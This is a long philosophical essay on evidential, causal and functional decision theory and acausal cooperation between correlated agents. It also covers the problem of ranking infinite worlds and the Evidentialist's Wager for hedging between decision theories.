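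Chewing gum protects you whether or not you have the gene. But suppose 95% of chewers have it and only 5% of other people do (both figures are invented). Then about 85% of chewers die young, compared with 15% of non-chewers. Someone who goes by these totals will give up gum to get the good news that she probably lacks the gene, which makes her more likely to die young. Causal decision theorists think people make the same mistake when they help distant strangers in order to learn that those strangers are helpful.

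The usual evidentialist answer is the tickle defence. The gene presumably leads you to chew gum by making you want it, and you can notice this wanting, or "tickle", before you decide. Suppose that, given your craving, you have a 90% chance of carrying the gene. If you then decide by thinking about the two studies, which the gene doesn't affect, your decision is no further evidence about whether you carry it, and the chance stays at 90% either way. Your risk of dying young is about 81% if you chew and 90% if you don't, so EDT recommends the gum. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn. If you know that the sprinkler was on, the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain.

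The defence works less well if the gene affects how people reason, or if they can't tell what they want. It may also be a problem for acausal cooperation. If your choice gives no further evidence about your genes once you've noticed your inclinations, it might give no further evidence about your counterparts either. Scott Buresh reasoned roughly like this in Hofstadter's experiment, when he treated his final choice as if it added nothing to what he had learned from his inclinations.

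You and a duplicate share the whole deliberation, including the part that comes after you notice your inclinations. You don't know how the deliberation ends until you finish it, so your final choice still gives you new evidence about the duplicate's choice. With a looser counterpart, the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the remaining deliberation you share. If you share a vague inclination to be generous but reason quite differently from there, your final choice may give you almost no evidence about theirs.

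Oesterheld also argues that the two correlations differ in kind. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, while agents with similar decision procedures choose alike as a matter of logic. Several theories therefore recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with your twin, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a version of causal decision theory (CDT) by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. But the distinction won't persuade a strict causal decision theorist, who thinks a logical connection is no more a form of influence than a statistical one.

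*ECL potential objections and FAQ* presses her with an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend Bet 1, because it pays more in both columns and you can't affect the past. But if the past determines what you do, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. A commenter sees no puzzle here, because you make the proposition true by taking Bet 2. Betting that way is sensible, but the proposition is about the past. Anyone who says that a choice today can "make" it true will struggle to explain why a choice can't also make something true about a counterpart in another galaxy.

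### What functional decision theory uses instead

Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't rely on what your act is evidence for. In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, its rule is

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here *P* is the agent's beliefs, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is a graph recording what would change if a given computation had a different result. A CDT agent imagines intervening on one physical act, while an FDT agent imagines intervening on the result of a computation, which changes the result in every copy of that computation. An FDT agent chews the gum for the same reason that she smokes in the lesion example, without having to examine her cravings first.

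To use the formula, you have to know what would follow if a computation gave a different result. The two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both show 7336. If the sum had been 7337, presumably both would show 7337. But it's unclear whether a third calculator that adds the numbers in the opposite order would also show 7337, or a fourth that uses a different method. It's also unclear whether 6288 + 1049 would go up by one. You can't work this out by arithmetic, because you have just supposed that arithmetic is different. A distant counterpart whose brain is built differently is at best like the fourth calculator.

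Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* counts the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as one of the main problems for functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares call working out the graph perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, their theory, though elsewhere they describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical.

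The LessWrong writer jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, thinks the problem has no solution because it isn't well posed. If a program halts with an output, standard systems of arithmetic can prove what that output is. Assuming a different output then creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including both that your counterpart cooperates and that it defects. FDT therefore needs a special kind of counterfactual about computations. Jessicata argues that no such counterfactuals exist, which would leave FDT undefined.

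*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a parable published a month later, defends counterfactuals in general without mentioning that post. In the parable, a robot launches a pizza on an hour-long route when a 15-minute one was available. The customer proves this by simulating both launches. The robot objects that a complete simulation would include its own programming, which never picks the short route, so the short route is impossible. The customer wins because delivery robots plan with simulations that leave out their own programming. When they try the complete simulation, they only see themselves starting another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

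This is a good account of ordinary planning, where you leave yourself out of the model so that you can try out different choices in it, but it helps FDT less. If you leave out your own reasoning but keep your twin's, the twin's choice stays fixed while yours varies, and you defect. To get cooperation you have to leave out both, which means you still have to ask which other computations count as the same as yours. The parable ends with the question of whether a complete simulation could ever be used for planning.

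*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, written before jessicata's post, offers another response. It concedes that FDT may be underdefined but holds that well-defined variants can achieve what FDT was meant to. You can also use conditional probabilities. While you are still deliberating, you don't know what your decision procedure will output, so you can ask how likely your twin is to cooperate given that the output is C. Methods exist for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and they don't require you to imagine false arithmetic. This approach is closer to EDT than to FDT, and jessicata explicitly excludes such "logical" versions of EDT from the criticism. Anyone who wants to cooperate with distant agents can therefore do so on evidential grounds, even if jessicata is right.

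### Who is close enough?

The case for acausal cooperation depends on your choice being evidence about agents who decide as you do but want different things. Near-duplicates mostly share your values and would promote them without any deal, so acausal cooperation would matter little if your choice were evidence only about them.

Oesterheld looks at the reasons for a choice to work out which distant choices it is evidence about. Suppose Anna injures her right arm and bandages it. When Bob injures his left arm, you expect him to bandage the left one, because you understand why Anna bandaged hers. But putting on a bandage doesn't lead Anna to expect people everywhere to start bandaging things. In the same way, if you help distant strangers because you find the argument for acausal cooperation convincing, you learn something about others who consider that argument, but nothing about agents who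 have never thought of it or who think it's ridiculous.

Looking at players' reasons also explains why you can't cheat by making an exception for yourself. Suppose Dennis wants the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reason for the exception has nothing to do with his name, so the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana.

Finnveden makes this more exact with the idea of analogous actions. If *x* and *y* are Alice's options and *x′* is the option of Bob's that corresponds to *x*, her acausal influence on Bob is

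P(Bob does *x′* | Alice does *x*) − P(Bob does *x′* | Alice does *y*),

calculated from Alice's beliefs. In the example at the start of this section it would be 1/3. The measure requires a clear match between her options and his, which can be hard to find when their values differ. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and you pay for a concert hall to please agents who love art. An art-loving counterpart could do the "same" thing by paying for a concert hall, or by serving values it doesn't share, perhaps by relieving some suffering. Only the second does you any good. It is also the better match if your reason for paying was to cooperate.

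Oesterheld expects many agents with other values to reason this way, because someone can follow a decision theory such as EDT and want almost anything. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* likewise argues that we probably have some acausal influence on extremely many agents, though less on those who resemble us less, and that we may be able to use only a small fraction of our total influence. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the theory but finds the premises needed to apply it very questionable, including that we have such counterparts with different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks correlation is plausibly much stronger among agents who share values.

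Someone could combine your decision theory with any goal, but that doesn't show how often it happens. People's views about decision theory come from the same temperament and upbringing as their moral views, and an agent with very different goals may well have reached them by thinking differently about everything else too.

Even following the same theory isn't always enough. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everybody who didn't volunteer gets $1 million. The agents can't choose at random, so they either all volunteer or all refuse, and refusing is better. If each agent has a serial number, FDT agents who choose a policy before looking at their numbers can settle on one volunteer, say number 412, and the other 999 each get $1 million. But there are 1,000 equally good policies of this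 kind, so this works only if all the agents break the tie in the same way, which two FDT agents from different planets would have no reason to do.

A commenter suggests that the agents might do better to decide at random whether to volunteer. If each volunteers with a probability of about 0.7%, the average agent can expect about $992,000, only slightly less than the $999,000 with one designated volunteer. The agents still have to arrive at the same probability, but they can calculate it from the payoffs.

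### Weak, negative and lopsided correlations

Oesterheld admits that most correlations in the real universe will be weak. He gives an example in which 99.99% of agents don't correlate with you at all, and your cooperating makes each of the others only 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of these others, you can still expect ten million more cooperators.

Oesterheld says this usually isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge prize, though it looks like one. If each of a million balls in a box has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. But this argument requires the chances to be mostly independent, and some of the doubts about acausal cooperation apply to every counterpart at once. If the 1% is the chance that your reasoning is linked to theirs at all, then ten million is an average over a 99% chance of nothing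 and a 1% chance of a billion.

If you are an ordinary member of an endless group, your choice to help can't be evidence that other members are less likely to help. That would take a negative correlation, which the formula at the start of this section rules out because a variance can't be less than zero. For example, suppose you think that 0.1% of the agents who have considered the question cooperate, and you learn that one agent picked at random does. You would raise your estimate, if only slightly, whereas with a negative correlation you would have to lower it.

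In a finite group, the average correlation can be negative, but only slightly. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always make the same choice. Oesterheld derives a limit for groups of any size *n*: the average covariance between two agents' choices can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), though it can be as high as 1/4. If the agents are all equally likely to cooperate, an average agent who cooperates should expect at most one fewer cooperator among the others than one who defects, but possibly as many as *n* − 1 more. The negative case therefore shouldn't worry you much unless you have reason to think you are unusually likely to choose the opposite of what others choose.

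You can't gain by making yourself contrary, either. If your choice isn't already linked to other agents' choices, you can simply defect. If it is, your decision to become contrary is evidence that they are becoming contrary too.

Acausal influence can also be lopsided, because agents may know different things. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, each of whom can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol has the same influence on Alice. None of them influences the remaining person, perhaps because they have already seen good evidence of what that person chose. If Alice sends money to Bob, the analogous act for Bob is to send money to Carol, so Alice loses her dollar. If she sends it to Carol, the analogous act for Bob is to send money to Alice, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent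 therefore benefits from helping those who influence it, who aren't always the ones it influences.

The same goes for gathering evidence. Suppose each influence of 0.5 is an even chance of complete influence or none, and that for 10 cents anyone can find out which it is for one link. If Alice checks whether she influences Bob, and pays only if she does, she saves 50 cents on average. But Bob's analogous policy is to pay only if he influences Carol, which halves what Alice can expect from him, so her average gain falls to 15 cents. She should instead check whether Carol influences her. Bob's analogous policy is then to pay only if Alice influences him. Her choice could benefit her only in those cases anyway, so she loses nothing she could expect from him, and her average gain rises to 90 cents.

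### Is there a right answer?

There may be no right answer about how strong a correlation is, though the discussion so far assumes there is one. You can test a guess about a mathematical statement by trying to prove it, and a bad method of guessing will eventually produce errors you can detect. But "if I help, they will probably help too" is a conditional prediction, so you can check it only if you help. You never see what would have accompanied the choice you didn't make.

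Two agents could therefore be equally good at mathematics, and know everything about each other's programs except what they will output, and still disagree about how their choices are connected. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate with Bob. Based on her methods of guessing, she thinks he would react badly, so she doesn't. Bob, using different methods, thinks he would have responded in kind. They miss a deal that both wanted, and neither ever finds out who was mistaken. Conversation wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut". He still has to judge what her program would do if he said it, which is another conditional prediction. Alice could test her beliefs by occasionally cooperating at random, but such experiments have drawbacks and can upset arrangements that already work.

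Reasoners have less room to disagree about whether one agent's choice is evidence about another's when the two agents are close copies than when they are strangers with different brains. Any competent reasoner will expect two nearly identical programs to give the same output. Very capable agents may also converge on the same methods of guessing if a few methods work far better than the rest.

The example of the unknown share shows how much two people can disagree about what their own choices indicate. Suppose both expect half of their counterparts to help, but one regards every share as equally likely, while the other is fairly sure that it lies between 40% and 60%. They would accept the same odds on what any single counterpart will do. But the first expects the share to be 33 percentage points higher if she helps than if she doesn't, while the second expects a difference of about one point.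 If their counterparts lived on Earth, they could watch a few hundred of them choose and find out whose range of likely shares was more realistic, but they will never observe any of the distant ones.

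## If every possible history happens somewhere, can a choice change the total?

You might take your decision to help somebody as evidence that more of your counterparts help too, but that is good news only if their extra help makes the world better. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people get help and infinitely many don't, whatever you do. Knutzen (2024) concludes in *Every History* that nothing we do ever makes the world as a whole better or worse.

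Knutzen first claims that an infinite universe contains every finite history that physics allows, for much the same reasons that it would contain duplicates of us. He then claims that nothing we do affects which histories occur, or how often. Suppose Ayumi needs help and you can give it with very little sacrifice. If you help, she will be better off, but somewhere else a duplicate of you is refusing to help a duplicate of her. Knutzen supposes that your duplicates help hers two-thirds of the time, and argues that physical laws, not your choice, determine this ratio. On this view, your help makes a difference locally, to Ayumi, but not globally.

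He uses "making a difference" to mean counterfactual dependence. You make a difference to something if it would have been different had you acted differently, and he thinks the ratio would have been two-thirds either way. On this view, helping only lets you learn that you live in one of the histories where Ayumi gets help.

The argument would still work if only 95% of possible histories occurred, because you still couldn't change the overall pattern. It also doesn't require duplicates who do absurd things, like those Satta objects to, because Knutzen considers only "live" options that someone with your character could really choose. He does assume that some people share your past and then choose differently, and he sees no reason to think that the actual histories leave out just those people.

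### Which concerns survive

Knobe and colleagues had already asked how an infinite universe should change our concerns, and they answered that it depends on the concern. Someone who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, so it makes no difference to her that infinitely many duplicates will go and infinitely many won't. A father who runs to comfort his crying daughter cares about her in particular, so learning that there are other girls exactly like her gives him no less reason to comfort her.

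Someone who donates to the Audubon Society to increase the total number of goldfinches is in a different position. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, she can't increase the total. The same is true of total happiness. Knobe and colleagues suggest that she ask herself whether she really cares about the total, or whether it would be enough to add some happiness without taking any away. They think you can still call one act better than another if you change the rule a little, for example by saying that you do right if you increase the happiness of some finite group and don't affect anyone else.

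People who value something for being unique have made a factual mistake. An art collector's painting has infinitely many exact copies, though she might be satisfied to own the only one within 10^100 parsecs. Someone who fears human extinction because the universe would then contain nothing like us makes the same mistake. But if she fears it because she loves particular people and institutions, the copies are no comfort.

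### Adding to infinity

Bostrom's version of the problem doesn't depend on duplicates. If the world already contains an infinite amount of happiness, adding or removing a finite amount leaves the total infinite. Someone who judges acts by the total should then be indifferent even to genocide. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

Carlsmith thinks this problem is fairly easy to solve, because you can count the welfare you add instead of the world's total. Raising ten people's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 10 units, however many other people exist. Bostrom objects that this abandons the aim of making the world better, but Carlsmith is content with the aim of helping people. Bostrom also objects that the method can't compare acts with infinitely many effects. Carlsmith agrees and considers this the harder problem. It is also the one that matters for acausal cooperation, where a single choice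 may be correlated with infinitely many others.

Under Bostrom's "class action" proposal, you treat your choice as standing for the choices of everyone whose decision correlates with yours, so you are no longer making a finite change to an infinite world. In Carlsmith's example, you can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. If infinitely many people like you face the same choice, an evidential decision theorist who donates can count infinitely many lives saved, but she must also count infinitely many lost holidays. When everything at stake here has a copy elsewhere, both sides of the comparison grow together, and she reaches the same verdict as if she had ignored everyone else.

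Class action still doesn't let you compare outcomes by their totals, though. If infinitely many people are at 1 and you raise all of them to 2, the total is infinite before and after. If you leave infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1, the total depends on the order in which you add them up. If you alternate between +2 and −1, the sum grows without limit, but if you add three −1s after each +2, it falls without limit.

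Carlsmith shows that comparing infinite worlds by their proportion of good lives means giving up the attractive principle that two worlds are equally good if each life in one can be paired with an equally good life in the other, regardless of who has which life. Suppose every fourth person has a good life in one world, every second person does in another, and everyone else is at zero. Both worlds contain infinitely many people of each kind, so their lives can be paired this way, and the principle implies that the worlds are equally good. But if the same people exist in both, and those with good lives in the first also have them in the second, the second is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. Carlsmith would give up the pairing principle, and anyone who wants class action to matter has to do the same.

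### Ways to rank infinite worlds

Suppose space is divided into equal regions, each with one person like you who can help one person like Ayumi. If they help, the helper loses 1 unit and the other person gains 10, for a net gain of 9. Every region also contains many other good lives, so the world's total is infinite. The results below compare helping with not helping, first when only you change your choice and then when everyone does.

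| How you compare the worlds | Only you help | Everyone like you helps |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | No difference | No difference |
| Person by person: better for some and worse for none | No verdict, because you lose 1 | No verdict, because every helper loses 1 |
| Region by region: better in some and worse in none | Better | Better |
| Average per region | No difference | Better by 9 |
| Totals inside a growing sphere | Better, with a gap that stays at 9 | Better, with a gap that grows without limit |

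If you rank worlds by their average, you need class action to make any difference, because 9 units spread over infinitely many regions don't change the average. If you compare worlds region by region or use growing spheres, you can justify helping Ayumi without class action.

Region-by-region comparison works less well for class action than the table suggests. If everything possible happens somewhere, then in some regions the helper crashes the car while driving Ayumi to hospital. Those regions are worse off when everyone helps, so the rule can't rank the two choices. You can avoid this by comparing each region's prospects instead of its actual results. If helping leaves a region 9 units better off nine times in ten and 1 unit worse off otherwise, the expected gain in each region is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, reports that Arntzenius, Bostrom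 and Meacham each proposed a method of this kind. Such methods are useful because few rankings of infinite worlds assign each world a number, which an ordinary expected value calculation requires.

Growing spheres can also handle a mixture of gains and losses, but the result depends on how far apart people are. If the same infinite population of happy people lived half as far apart, a large sphere would contain eight times as many of them, and the world would count as better even though nobody's life had improved. Averages per region have the same problem.

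You also have to decide whether to compare worlds by places and times or by people. Carlsmith imagines infinitely many immortal people who start out happy, and each day one more becomes sad forever. On any day, only finitely many are sad and infinitely many are happy, but each person has a finite number of happy days followed by endless sad ones. In a second world, the happiness and sadness are swapped. The original world is better at every time, but the swapped one is better for every person. Carlsmith would choose the swapped world, because he thinks people matter more fundamentally than times. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to distrust growing spheres, but comparing person by person can't rank two worlds if even one person is worse off while others gain.

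### When class action answers Knutzen

Knutzen says you would make a global difference if you could affect the proportion of people who help. So he doesn't rely on the pairing principle, and the disagreement is about whether your choice is related to the proportion in the right way.

Suppose you don't know whether the laws of physics make one-third or two-thirds of your duplicates help, and you think the two are equally likely. If you treat your own choice as a sample, helping makes two-thirds twice as likely as one-third. You then expect 5/9 of your duplicates to help, compared with 4/9 if you refuse. If each helper produces a gain of 9 units, the expected gain in the average region is 5 units if you help and 4 if you refuse. An evidential decision theorist who ranks worlds by their average therefore values helping one unit per region more than refusing.

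If she already knew the ratio was exactly two-thirds, she would expect 6 units per region whatever she did. She would have no global reason to help, and Knutzen would be right about her even though she accepts evidential decision theory.

Nobody knows precisely what share of your exact duplicates will help. Knobe and colleagues argue that the frequency of an event across the universe equals its quantum-mechanical probability. To find the share, you would have to calculate, before you had decided, how likely you were to help, given the state of your brain.

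Causal decision theorists will still deny that you have a reason to help when helping is only evidence of what your counterparts do and has no influence on them. Knobe and colleagues take this position in a footnote about a novelist deciding whether to work or watch television. They grant that working would maximise the expected frequency with which his counterparts work, but they presuppose causal decision theory and set the point aside because he can't affect any of them.

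Knutzen's definition of making a difference leads to the same result only if you hold the other duplicates' choices fixed when you imagine choosing differently. A functional decision theorist wouldn't, so for her the ratio changes too, at least if enough duplicates share her decision procedure. Physical laws explain the ratio, but this doesn't help Knutzen, because they produce it through all those people's deliberations.

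Under all of these theories, you can't change which histories occur. Even if the share who help is 5/9 instead of 4/9, infinitely many Ayumis still go without help. If your only goal is that a certain kind of suffering never happens anywhere, you can't achieve it, with or without class action.

The choice of decision theory also changes the size of the stakes. A causal decision theorist counts one person helped, while an evidential decision theorist may count infinitely many. This difference matters if you aren't sure which theory is right, a case MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*.

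### Effects that never stop

Knutzen assumes that the effects of our actions eventually die out. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, thinks it plausible that they don't. If you raise your hand near a window, some of the light that bounces off it goes into space, where it slightly changes the mass of a black hole, which changes the path of other light, and so on. If the universe lasts forever and keeps producing new galaxies, one of these changes will eventually trigger a telescope and win an astronomer a prize, and others will start wars. Almost any act then has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

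Giving money to a good charity has some short-term value *m*, and using it to burn down a neighbour's house has some short-term value *n*. Their totals are *m* + ∞ − ∞ and *n* + ∞ − ∞, and neither is defined. If you assume that good outweighs bad in the long run, both totals are infinite, so the two acts have equal value. Assuming that good and bad balance doesn't help either, because the sum can keep wandering further from zero in both directions even as the average effect per region tends towards zero.

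The problem remains even if you doubt that the universe is like this. If you are 99.99% sure that it isn't, the expected value of an act that would otherwise be worth *k* is 0.9999*k* + 0.0001 × (∞ − ∞), which is still undefined. The problem also isn't limited to utilitarians. It arises for anyone who thinks an infinitely good or bad outcome would be relevant to what they should do.

Schwitzgebel concludes that we shouldn't judge acts by their total expected consequences over the life of the cosmos. He thinks we should give less weight to distant consequences or ignore those beyond some range, and accept that no such policy will be entirely elegant. Carlsmith shows that discounting can justify terrible acts. In his example, people stand in a line where the first place has a weight of 1 and each later place has half the weight of the one before. Moving one happy person, at +1, from second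 place to first adds half a unit. That would justify making everyone from fourth place onwards suffer, because infinitely many people at −1 in those places subtract only a quarter of a unit.

Schwitzgebel's argument is convincing against comparing totals but less so against comparing prospects region by region. You have no idea whether the donation or the arson will lead to more wars in distant regions, so each of those regions has the same prospects either way, and you can choose by comparing *m* with *n*. Schwitzgebel rejects the similar approach of treating the later terms of the two sums as equal and subtracting them, because subtracting infinite series leads to absurdities. Comparing one region at a time avoids this problem because you never add up the series. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, likewise argue that under many extensions of totalism you can reason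 as if only the part of the universe you can predictably affect existed. They add that unlikely scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects still cause serious problems.

You can choose between acts by comparing their prospects, even though there may be no fact about which act would have turned out better. Suppose your help is worth 9 units here, and its side effects randomly raise or lower the value of every other region by about 90. Across *N* regions, the random changes typically add up to about 90√*N*, so they soon far outweigh the 9 units.

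If everyone like you helps, the gain is 9 units in each region, or 9*N* in total, while the random changes still grow only with the square root of *N* (assuming they are independent from region to region). Over a million regions, the gain is 9 million units and the random changes come to about 90,000. In a large enough sphere, a world where everyone helps will almost certainly be better than one where nobody does, although no single act of help could have such a reliable effect.

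### Do copies count?

All of these sums give helping a second Ayumi the same value as helping the first. Someone might think instead that an exact repetition of a good life adds nothing. On this view, class action would add nothing in an infinite universe, because every possible kind of life already exists there.

Schwitzgebel considers a universe that runs from a big bang to a big crunch and then repeats exactly. Two runs might be worth twice as much as one, the same as one, something in between, or even less than one. He argues against the view that repetition adds nothing by imagining a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, greeting the same reeds and fish each time as if they were new. If you stopped it and explained that it had done all this before, it would still want to see what was around the next bend, and you would harm it by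 taking that away.

The analogy is imperfect because a single goldfish loses its future when you stop it, while nobody loses anything if a duplicate never exists. It works better for the choice to help Ayumi, because her duplicates exist whether or not anyone helps them, and each one is in need.

Schwitzgebel allows that the first occurrence of a good event may be special and that repetitions may be worth less. But if each copy were worth half as much as the one before, infinitely many copies would be worth only twice as much as one, and any copies added to those would add no value. He therefore assumes that the value of a repetition doesn't shrink towards zero. On that assumption, an infinitely repeating universe is infinitely good, provided that good outweighs bad on large scales. He believes it does, because he thinks flourishing lives are worth having even if they contain a lot of suffering.

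### Doing good around here

Faced with an argument that nothing matters, Knutzen thinks it much more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that we have no reason to help people in need. He recommends limiting the aim of doing good to "around here", which could include every place we could ever physically affect.

He thinks this causes trouble for people who want to judge everything impartially, from what Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. In some histories humanity dies out in the Pleistocene, in others it spreads through space for billions of years, and all of them happen. He asks why it should matter, from that point of view, which history is ours. He grants that an impartial theory could have a rule for ranking infinite worlds that favors saving humanity, but he doubts that the rule would explain why we should care.

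The question is easier if you think about Ayumi instead of histories. If you refuse to help her, she suffers, and nobody elsewhere suffers less because of it. You don't move to a different history and leave her better off in the old one. An impartial person can care about her suffering without giving their own location special importance. Knutzen calls his challenge strong but not decisive.

He finds local concern easier to explain if some of our reasons aren't about producing good outcomes. If people have a dignity that we must respect, slavery is as wrong in an infinite universe as in a finite one. Similarly, the philosopher Johann Frick argues that preserving humanity is a fitting response to its value, whether or not doing so makes the world better. Samuel Scheffler adds that our lives and projects are closely connected to humanity's future, so we can care about it much as we care about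 our friends.

Someone who cares only about what happens in her own part of the universe gains nothing from acausal cooperation, because her counterparts can do good only in places she doesn't care about. Knutzen's reason for limiting concern in this way is that nobody can improve the whole. That is a good reason for a causal decision theorist, or for someone who already knows how many of her counterparts will help. But an evidential decision theorist who doesn't know can still treat her choice as evidence that the whole universe is better or worse, if she can rank infinite worlds in a way that reflects the difference.

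## Should the number of counterparts decide which decision theory to follow?

Philosophers disagree so much about decision theory that few people can be certain which theory is right. In an argument called the Evidentialist's Wager, MacAskill and colleagues claim that an altruist who is unsure should usually act as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, even if she thinks causal decision theory (CDT) is much more likely to be correct, because her counterparts multiply the stakes under EDT but add nothing to them under CDT. Three of MacAskill's four co-authors had each thought of the argument independently of him. One of them was Treutlein, whose *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018) had already outlined wagers for the view that Oesterheld's theory should affect what we do.

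The main example is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Suppose for now that she is never wrong. Under EDT you take only box B, because you then expect to save ten people instead of one, a difference of nine lives. Under CDT you take both boxes, because that gets you one more dose whatever is in box B, a difference of one life.

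Let *p* be your credence in EDT, or how likely you think it is to be the right theory. If you weight the stakes under each theory by your credence in it, you take one box when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/10.

Now suppose that *N* people, including you, face this choice and are certain to choose alike. Under EDT, 9*N* lives are at stake, but under CDT there is still only one, because you can't affect what the others do. You take one box if

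*p* × 9*N* > (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* > 1/(9*N* + 1).

If you are the only one, you need a credence in EDT above 1/10. With 1,000 people, anything above 1/9,001 is enough.

The same reasoning applies to any sacrifice. If you give up *c* by helping, and under EDT you can expect an acausal benefit *G* from the choices that correlate with yours, then helping gains you *G* − *c* under EDT and loses you *c* under CDT. The wager favours helping if *pG* > *c*, where *p* is your credence in EDT. In the medical example, *c* is 1 and *G* is 9*N* + 1.

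MacAskill and colleagues use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which lowers the stakes under EDT from 9 lives to 8.8. If your credence in EDT is 1%, your counterparts have to multiply those stakes by 11.25 before you should take one box. Even if they aren't duplicates of you, 1,025 counterparts are enough if your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same.

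There could be enough counterparts to decide which theory to follow even if the universe is finite. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives of normal length. If one in a trillion of those people faced a similar choice and was weakly correlated with you, you would have 10,000 counterparts. Nobody knows how many people will face such choices, but the number required is small.

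### Should you hedge between theories?

The wager assumes that you should hedge by letting a theory you think is probably wrong decide what you do if enough is at stake under it. You might instead think that you should do whatever the correct theory recommends.

Two versions of Newcomb's problem make that hard to accept. In the first, box A contains $980,000, box B contains $1 million or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT the two options are equally good, at $990,000 each, while under CDT taking both boxes is $980,000 better. Even if you are 90% sure of EDT, you should surely take both, since that is no worse under EDT. In the second version, box A is empty. The options are then equally good under CDT, but under EDT taking only box B is $980,000 better, so you should take only box B even if you are 90% sure of CDT. Neither theory alone supports both choices.

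MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that contains a conclusive proof of the correct decision theory. You can read it for $5 before choosing between the boxes of medicine. Under either theory, paying $5 and then doing what that theory recommends is worse than doing the same thing without paying. Yet with several lives at stake, not buying the book seems reckless.

You could accept all this and still refuse the wager. Breaking a tie in favour of a theory you doubt, or paying $5 to find out which theory is right, is a much smaller step than letting a 1% credence overrule a 99% one. The main evidence for taking that larger step is a pair of cases with larger stakes. In one, you might gain a million doses by leaving behind a stick of gum, and most people feel they should leave the gum. In the other, you might gain a stick of gum by leaving behind a million doses,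 and taking both boxes seems right. MacAskill and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT. This is evidence that people hedge, though they may be wrong to do so.

Hedging also leads to a regress. To combine two decision theories you need a second-order theory, but you should presumably be unsure about that too, so you need a third-order theory, and so on. One second-order theory, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow whichever first-order theory you find most likely, and you can't rule it out completely. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it. They leave open whether you should hedge, and argue only that if you should, you should generally follow EDT.

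### Comparing the stakes

To say that more is at stake under EDT, you need a common unit. Finding one is a well-known problem for people who are unsure about morality. If you are torn between a theory that requires you to push one person in front of a trolley to save five and a theory that forbids it, you can't work out from either theory how many lives saved would equal one forbidden killing.

The comparison is easier here because EDT and CDT disagree about probabilities, not about what is valuable. An altruist can value ten lives ten times as much as one under either theory. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the same values for both. They rely on a theorem by James Joyce, which covers both theories, for people whose values have to be worked out from their preferences. The theorem allows preferences and beliefs to depend on a supposition, which the two theories treat differently. But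 the theories agree when the supposition is trivially true, so you can work out a single set of values from that case.

Critics might say that this method is rigged. People who are unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare face a similar choice of units. If they choose units so that the two views assign the same values in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is worth a billion under the total view and one under the average view. The total view then determines the choice in nearly every case where the two views disagree.

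MacAskill and colleagues reply that their method can also favour CDT. Suppose you can donate a certain $10,000 to charity or give it up for a probable $20,000 donation. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as you do, and gives what he gets to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The twin lowers the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves them at $10,000 under CDT.

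Critics can still point out that in a large world the method almost always favours EDT. They could propose scaling the theories so that the stakes are equal under both in every decision. The number of counterparts would then make no difference, and you would follow whichever theory you found more likely. But an altruist who aims to save lives would naturally count them, and she would need a reason to treat nine thousand lives under one theory as equal to one life under the other.

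### How much do you care about distant patients?

If you care only about your own patients, the number of doses your counterparts get doesn't matter to you, and *N* drops out of the calculation. Weaker concern for distant people has a similar effect. Suppose you discount them so heavily that all your counterparts' patients together matter to you only as much as the patients of five perfectly correlated doctors nearby. The stakes under EDT are then six times what they would be without counterparts. If your credence in EDT is 1%, they would have to be 11.25 times as high for you to take one box, so you take both.

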